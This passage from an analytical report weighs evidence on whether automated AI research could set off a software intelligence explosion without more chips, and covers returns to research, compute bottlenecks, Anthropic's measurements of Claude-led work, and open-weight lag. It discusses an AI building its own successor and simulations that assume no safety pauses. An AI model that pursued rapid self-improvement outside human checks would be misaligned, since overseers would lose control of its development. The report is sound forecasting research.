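| Scher (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Tracking a score |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main result | 6 times | 2 to 50 | Both |
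| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 | Statistical model |

Two other calculations in the second Ho study gave 10 and 20 times a year. Ho's best guess of about 10 times a year, with a range of 2 to 50, counts every stage of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure on a narrower measure, with the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 falling 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

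The ranges are wide mainly because usable data is scarce. Little information about training compute has been available since 2024, and models soon get nearly full marks on any given test, so few tests stay useful for more than a few years. Fitting a trend to a handful of points can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that counted as a month's progress, compute efficiency would improve about 244 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

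Statistical models use more of the data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, although their methods clearly differed in quality. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have led the study to overestimate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

The studies also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later studies include some gains from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason, but none captures them fully because developers reveal so little about the compute they use for it. These gains can be large. The first reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold improvement on some science and mathematics tests, although they also need more compute each time someone uses them. Developers may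 also train models to do well on particular tests, which would make scores overstate progress on everything else.

Respectable estimates of software efficiency growth differ enough that they could support either conclusion, that AI progress has been mostly hardware or that it has been mostly software. If compute grows fivefold a year, software accounts for 30% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, when efficiency doubles each year, 41% when it triples, and 59% when it grows tenfold.

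### Methods that pay off at large scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this suspicious, because the two models' designs aren't that different.

Gundlach and colleagues offer part of an explanation. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Every innovation they tested this way brought less than a fourfold gain, and most brought far less. The gains also overlapped. If their separate gains multiplied, four newer components would have made training 3.4 times as efficient, but a transformer with all four was only 1.3 times as efficient as one with none, or 2.7 times by another comparison. The researchers liken replacing components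 to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably work even worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much of the car's improvement came from the newer engine.

The transformer's growing advantage over the older LSTM design, from 6.3-fold to 26-fold, comes from the researchers' second set of experiments, in which they trained both designs at a range of sizes. According to the curves they fitted, ten times as much compute removed about 19% of the avoidable prediction error for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM. An LSTM would have needed about 24 times as much compute to improve by 19%, so the transformer's advantage more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

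A second change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, also mattered more at large scale. OpenAI researchers proposed a rule in 2020 under which a hundredfold increase in compute meant a model 29 times as large but only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each for the same increase in compute. The old rule did little harm at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but in a run of 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations it wasted almost 90% of the compute.

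When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to that size, the total gain over an LSTM was about 21,400-fold. The switch to transformers accounted for 846-fold, the better division of the budget for almost tenfold, and everything else they considered for only about 2.5-fold.

None of the LSTM runs reached 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and the largest transformer runs used about 10<sup>18</sup>, so the result depends on the curves holding for at least another five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small changes in the curves have large effects on the estimate. A revised version of the study raises the two measured advantages from 6.3 and 26 to 7.9 and 29, yet lowers its estimate of the total gain between 2012 and 2023 from 6,930-fold to 3,360-fold. Making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger gives estimates between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Researchers have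 also spent years learning to train large transformers, and a similar effort might have made large LSTMs better than these curves predict.

Other evidence on whether the benefits of methods depend on scale is mixed. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs, but another comparison, which included a hybrid of the two, found little difference. The claim that a few important methods work much better at scale seems plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is in the biggest models.

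### How much came from better data

Scale can't easily explain the most recent progress. OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 broke this pattern. Capabilities still improved quickly. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Ho thinks better data probably explains more of the past year's improvement than scale-dependent methods do.

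An experiment by the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 compared data with model design. The team chose a published design and a public collection of training text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of the two. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, while the same change in design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

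The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, filtered by a program trained to predict which text would improve a model. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gains overlapped. Making both changes improved efficiency about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold.

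This probably overstates how much data matters for the leading models. A small model can store little, so each piece of text has to be worth learning. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering would leave so little text that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. The podcast's team also thinks that better designs helped mainly by making large training runs possible, for example by keeping the calculations stable. Small experiments can't measure that benefit. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, whose researchers reported a tenfold gain for their best data set. But most common collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another.

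If better data drove much of AI progress, hardware limits and software limits are harder to separate. Developers can buy data much as they buy chips, and Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs. That favours rich developers more than a shortage of ideas would. Developers can also use a large model to write new training text. Estimates of software progress usually leave out that model's compute, as they do with distillation, so some of the gain that researchers credit to better data came from chips they didn't count. Filtering can't keep bringing gains forever, since most of the collections in the podcast's experiment were selected from the same web archive.

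### Why hardware and software are not separate limits

Suppose a developer goes from 100 chips to 10,000 and adopts a method that makes 100 chips twice as productive but 10,000 chips eight times as productive. Its effective compute rises 800-fold. If it bought the chips first, they accounted for a 100-fold gain and the method for an eightfold gain. If it adopted the method first, the method accounted for a twofold gain and the chips for a 400-fold gain. Both ways of dividing the credit are correct, because each input made the other more valuable.

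Progress in language models may have depended on combining modern chips with modern methods. On the first set of estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM trained with 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations would be only as good as a modern transformer trained with about 10<sup>19</sup>, the size of the largest runs in the podcast's experiment. Modern chips would therefore have achieved very little with the old methods. But in the smallest runs, modern methods were only about six times as efficient as the old ones, so they would have achieved little without modern chips.

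The measured speed of software progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. A modern transformer's efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, just because developers keep using more compute, but it doesn't grow at all relative to a slightly simpler transformer. Estimates can therefore show fast software progress even if nobody has had an important new idea for years.

The main limit on AI progress has probably changed over time. Language models lacked an important method until 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer. After that, compute seems to have been the tighter limit for several years, since developers got most of the transformer's benefit by buying more chips. Some later ideas also had to wait for hardware. Ho suggests that training a model to reason would have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important for models the size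 of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Another important idea may still be missing, because past growth rates can't show whether today's approach will stop improving before it reaches advanced AI.

Because some methods work better at larger scale, the same published algorithm may help large developers more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues found efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for leading ones. At those rates, five years of published research would make a small developer's training about 8 times as efficient and a large developer's about 98 times. If these estimates are right, openness would favour the owners of chips even more than Bostrom supposed.

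### How much compute goes into finding better methods

Developers also need chips to discover better methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only around a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went mostly to experiments, but also to generating data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

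Much smaller companies also seem to spend only a minority of their research compute budgets on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used stock market filings to study two Chinese developers. Final training runs took 22.6% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute over a year, and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

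The OpenAI figure is rough because it relies on documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over time. All three figures also measure spending rather than the number of calculations. Chips often sit idle while researchers fix a failed experiment or prepare the next one, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of calculations than of spending.

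Even so, the spending shows another way software progress may depend on hardware. Estimates of software progress count only the compute that trained each model. If a developer runs ten times as many experiments and finds a better method, the whole gain counts as software, even though the chips used for those experiments helped produce it.

Nobody can tell from the existing data how much chips contributed to improvements in software. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute at leading laboratories both grew about threefold a year, the same rate at which software efficiency improved in the 2024 estimate. Because staff and compute grew at the same rate, their effects can't be separated. More chips may have led to better methods by letting researchers test more ideas. Or the extra researchers may have been responsible, and used so many chips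 only because they had them. Which explanation is right will matter much more once AI can do the researchers' work but can't supply more chips.

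## Whether AI that does AI research can advance without more chips

If AI systems could do all of a laboratory's research, the laboratory would have far more research labour but no more chips. Its progress would depend on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and on how much its automated researchers could learn without extra compute for experiments. No laboratory has been in this position yet, so the evidence comes from models fitted to past progress and from the effects AI is already having on research.

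### How returns to research set the pace

In the simple model of a software explosion, progress accelerates only if the returns to software research, *r*, are above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the one before, but the automated workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the last. That is 1.35 times as long if *r* is 0.7, and 0.89 times as long if *r* is 1.2. The table shows both cases when the first doubling takes a month.

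| Doubling of efficiency | Days needed if *r* = 0.7 | Days needed if *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 27 |
| Third | 55 | 24 |
| Fourth | 74 | 22 |
| Fifth | 100 | 19 |
| All five (a 32-fold gain) | 300 | 122 |

Progress slows down when *r* is 0.7, but software still becomes 32 times as good in ten months. Forethought, which uses this example, thinks this gain may be similar to a year's improvement in today's leading systems from software and hardware together. When *r* is 1.2, the time each doubling takes shrinks so fast that an unlimited number would fit into just over nine months. That can't happen, so *r* must fall as software approaches its physical limits, and the formula is a guide only to the early stages.

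The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas get harder to find, so a self-improving system would need more and more effort for each gain. There is plenty of evidence for this. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. But diminishing returns prevent an acceleration only if they are steep enough. Forethought cites an estimate, possibly too high, that *r* has been about 7 for computing hardware. At that value, each halving of the cost of computing takes only about 10% more research than the last, so a research workforce that doubled with each halving would still have sped up. Thorstad's objection therefore depends on an empirical question, whether each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the one before.

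### Where the estimate of 1.2 comes from

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields for Forethought in March 2025. The best data came from image recognition, where Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Other central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stopped growing.

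In August 2025, Forethought published a central estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it five times.

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
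| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The two upward adjustments together multiply the estimate by 2.9, and both rely heavily on judgement. Without them, the same reductions would leave *r* at about 0.4, and progress would slow from the start. Some upward adjustment seems right, because a smarter model is worth more to a laboratory than the same model at half the price. But nobody has measured how much more, and the prediction that progress will accelerate depends on the size of that difference.

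Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after AI had fully automated research. In their scenario, a laboratory replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They assumed that software progress would immediately speed up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, and that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits. In their simulations, *r* falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the efficiency doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress then begins to slow.

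Davidson and Houlden concluded that such a laboratory would have about a 60% chance of making more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of making more than ten. Three years of progress means roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or about the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They assumed full automation, a fixed number of chips, and no pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Continued growth in compute would add to the progress. They say they don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

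The 60% depends less on acceleration than one might expect. In the simulations, software accounts for half of recent progress, so software progress at eight times its usual speed would bring four years of overall progress in a year, even if it never got faster. The simulations also account for researchers duplicating one another's work, which reduces the acceleration. With typical settings and *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the table of doublings above. A laboratory could therefore get several years ahead without an explosion in the strict sense if the initial speed-up was large.

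The months it takes to train a new leading model are a less serious obstacle than they might seem. If methods become 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. A version of the simulation that includes retraining gives broadly the same results.

### Why a shortage of compute could hold automated researchers back

A million automated researchers might have a million ideas and still need chips to find out which of them work. Davidson and Houlden's simulations include experimental compute, but they assume that labour can replace it fairly easily. Critics of the software explosion dispute this, and economists have a standard formula for stating the disagreement precisely:

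*Y* = [*aK<sup>ρ</sup>* + (1 − *a*)*L<sup>ρ</sup>*]<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

Here *Y* is the speed of software progress, *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *a* is the weight given to compute. *ρ* (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *ρ* is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can add to progress.

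Today's labour, compute and speed all equal 1 here, and both inputs have equal weight. If compute stays fixed, labour grows without limit and *ρ* is negative, *L<sup>ρ</sup>* shrinks towards zero and speed approaches 0.5<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>. With *ρ* at −0.2, this is 0.5<sup>−5</sup>, or 32 times today's speed. The table shows how much faster progress becomes for three values of *ρ*.

| Research labour | *ρ* = −0.4 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = 0 |
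|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 times as fast | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

At 32 times today's speed, a year of software progress would take 11 days. But progress couldn't continue at that speed. Ideas would keep getting harder to find, and extra labour would no longer make up for it, because automation would have made chips, rather than researchers, the limit on research.

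In an April 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson reports that economic estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American manufacturing that found an elasticity of 0.7, equivalent to a *ρ* of about −0.4. They concluded that an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient. Even with *ρ* at −0.4, though, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden imagine would make software progress nearly five times as fast at first.

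### Whether factories are a good guide to AI research

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas full automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also count workers without considering how clever or fast they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a laboratory would progress if everyone there were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. Studies covering longer periods also tend to find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because firms reorganize around whatever is plentiful, which automated researchers might do in weeks.

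His best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs to research grow. A critic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are useful. If a laboratory uses better methods to build a more powerful model, a test at 1% of that model's size still takes 1% of the compute.

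Davidson replies that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near full size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but there is no clear sign that it did.

He concludes that *ρ* for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute has little effect until labour has grown roughly 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the recent pace of about tenfold a year, that rise would equal five years of progress. His estimate is therefore roughly in line with the later simulations, which gave about 60% for three years of progress and 20% for ten.

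### What laboratories' own spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data from AI laboratories instead of factories. Its 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. A laboratory should buy much more compute per employee if it can easily replace people with compute, but should hardly change the ratio if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

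The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute depends on what laboratories are assumed to have been buying. If they were buying compute, its price fell steeply and compute per employee rose even more steeply, which gives an elasticity of 2.58 and makes the two strong substitutes. If they were buying experiments close in size to their largest models, the price rose, because the models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Laboratories kept paying for these experiments instead of switching to more staff, which gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

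The data is too weak to show which estimate is right. The staff counts include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In their data, the number of large experiments a laboratory could run therefore never changes, which they warn could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. When they calculated compute prices differently, the other estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, a value at which labour and compute are mild complements.

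Whether the elasticity is just below or just above 1 may not matter much in practice, even though only an elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's speed, so progress could accelerate greatly before reaching it.

An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with the past decade. With zero elasticity, if the number of large experiments stayed constant while staff numbers multiplied, the additional researchers should have contributed nothing, and software progress should have slowed as ideas got harder to find. Labour can therefore probably make up for some missing experiments, but the historical data include nothing close to a thousandfold increase in labour, so we don't know whether it could still do so at that scale.

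### Whether the feedback loop is already strong enough

AI may start to speed up its own development before it can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers must be greater than 1:

- **The return to research**, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. They assume that both have tripled each year, so this is about 1.
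- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with Epoch AI's index of test results, and estimate this number at about 6.5. In other words, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- **The effect of capability on research**, or how much each additional point on the index raises a laboratory's research effort. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

The missing number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research per point. At this threshold, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort. That is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

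To see whether AI has reached the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's staff thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

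Even 9% per point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain. Also, staff who are four times as productive at their own tasks don't make the laboratory's research four times as productive, because research also needs compute. A twofold gain would be only 4% per point.

But the threshold is also uncertain, because it is based on software efficiency tripling each year, and Epoch AI's best guess is closer to tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Progress could therefore already be self-sustaining, although the lower estimates of the productivity gain suggest that it isn't.

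Cunningham and colleagues expect gains in AI capability to help research more and more. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have been 1% or less at the start, so the effect on research may be recent and small in absolute terms. Still, a laboratory short of chips would be unlikely to increase that share so much unless it found the AI useful.

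They also give several reasons why an acceleration might be brief. In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents quickly found cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more. The evidence on the agents comes from a single run.

AI may also improve only some parts of the process. If two steps each use half the training compute, making one infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. Acceleration could then be limited to work that is easy to check, such as optimizing code, and leave AI no better at choosing research directions or doing most jobs in the wider economy.

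Researchers with a fixed stock of chips might also discover methods that work best at large scale and have too little compute to use them. But researchers may have found so many methods of this kind because they expected their compute to keep growing. If no new chips were coming, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

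Better AI also brings in revenue that laboratories can spend on more chips, which might sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues warn that politics could interfere. They note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Why more copies might not be enough

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Many models of an intelligence explosion instead treat a better AI as equivalent to more copies. They imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT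 models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster but has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and progress accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1.

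Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate compares growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold. Other published estimates have central values between 0.8 and 4.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the part of this growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli finds a return for capability of 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

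Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are based on noisy and partly outdated published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a sturdier result. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model.

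Including experimental compute, which the model leaves out, could change the answer. Tadepalli mentions estimates that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and that spending on it grows 3.7-fold a year. If spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, total research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the return for efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.8. This assumes labour and compute grow together. With chips fixed, each doubling of labour would produce only a third of a doubling in research effort, so the return would be about 0.27 and progress would slow sharply.

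Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller adjustment for fixed compute, from 4 to 3. They reasoned that past growth in compute hadn't let laboratories run more of the largest experiments, so they attributed most software progress to labour. Much of the disagreement between those who predict an explosion and those who predict a fizzle is therefore about whether additional small experiments contributed to past progress.

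### What laboratories report about automated research

Anthropic has published one of the more direct measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

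If the 26% of work led by Claude took no staff time and people did the rest at the old speed, the laboratory would get through only about 35% more work. This is much less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, although Claude may also help with tasks that people lead.

Anthropic's figures also provide a rough check on Tadepalli's estimate for capability. If AI takes over 60% of the remaining work each time its time horizon doubles, it should have taken over about 70% between February and August. By Anthropic's measure, it took over about a quarter. If that slower rate were typical, the return for capability would be about 0.8 instead of 3.45, and capability could also be a bottleneck. The comparison covers one company for half a year, and a laboratory may take time to hand over work that its AI can already do.

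Other figures show rapid change but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had reported that the code each engineer contributed per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), a securities filing put the increase at more than 45-fold by the third quarter. More code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, and research can't have sped up anywhere near that much. Technical workers in a METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

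AI is also getting better at research judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. But such tests cover only single decisions, and leading models still fail most complex debugging problems.

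In August 2025, before these results, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong track records whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. These forecasts aren't directly comparable, since an AI could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

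### Experiments that could settle the question

Past data can't separate the effects of labour and compute, but an experiment could. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. A shortage of chips would be a weak constraint if teams with twice as many researchers did almost as well as teams with twice as many researchers and twice as much compute, and a strong one if the extra researchers hardly helped.

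This would be expensive, but the laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of hiring people. That would also be more relevant, since it would show what additional automated researchers can do with a fixed budget for experiments. A cheaper but less reliable option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

In another useful experiment, researchers would develop methods with only small amounts of compute, then test the best ones in much larger training runs. If methods that work at small scale usually work at large scale, automated researchers could learn a lot from small experiments. Larger versions of the Dwarkesh Podcast's experiment could also show how much of the software progress in leading models came from better data, which a laboratory might not be able to keep improving at the same rate.

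The laboratories already have some of the missing information, including how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI, and how much compute they have used to train models since 2024. Publishing these figures would considerably improve the estimates of returns. Testing small-scale methods at full size would still take as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies could do it.

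## How long a software lead lasts before others catch up

A laboratory that automated its research would gain power from the resulting discoveries only while its rivals lacked them. How long this lead lasts depends on how methods spread, and a developer can prevent some kinds of spread much more easily than others.

### How methods reach rivals

| Route | What a rival gets | What the developer can do about it |
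|---|---|---|
| Publication | The method itself | Keep it secret |
| Open-weight release | A trained model to run, study and build on | Keep the parameters private |
| Distillation | Some of a model's skills, but not the methods behind them | Block suspicious users, or stop selling access |
| Staff moves and gossip | Methods, and knowledge of what failed | Pay people to stay, and tell fewer of them |
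| Theft | Anything on the developer's computers | Improve security |
| Independent rediscovery | The method | Very little, except hide that the result is possible |

A developer has full control only over publication and open-weight release. It has partial control over distillation, because rivals need access to the model, but if it refuses to sell access it also gives up the income.

Rediscovery can be quick once people know that something works. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics who knew only the outline of its design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold's accuracy score at about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that it took about half the compute. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs, so secrecy had delayed a fairly good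 imitation by only seven months.

Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving during those months. Leaders also benefit from copying, because large laboratories read the academic literature and hire researchers from smaller ones. A small developer therefore can't count on gaining more from copying than it loses.

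### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each open-weight model's release and the first day a public closed model had scored as well. The scores come from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model matched one that Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon can afford far more chips than Moonshot, so access to hardware alone doesn't easily explain the difference between the two.

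Other researchers use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own capabilities index and lists a separate result for cybersecurity in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), also covers hacking skills, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, combines 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

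| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General index, Ergo | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
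| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private tests suggests the shorter estimates are too low. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, and followers may do this more than leaders. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of tests they chose, but they preferred Fable for their own work.

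It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, but only about five to six months to match the first models that could reliably carry out long tasks on a computer. The cybersecurity gap measured by AISI has also narrowed; it was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. But the average gap measured by Epoch AI rose from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026, and according to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest in January 2025.

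A gap in months can also make a follower look closer than it is. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The best models have gained about 14 points a year, so a follower improving at that pace would need almost seven months to catch up even if the leader stopped improving. The four-month and seven-month figures differ because progress comes in jumps, and a follower may have matched a four-month-old model just after the leader released a much better one.

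For the same reason, these studies can't include leads that haven't ended. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability it had ever recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

### Why gaps between released models can mislead

Developers have their models for some time before the public does. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable, the public version, about 114 days later.

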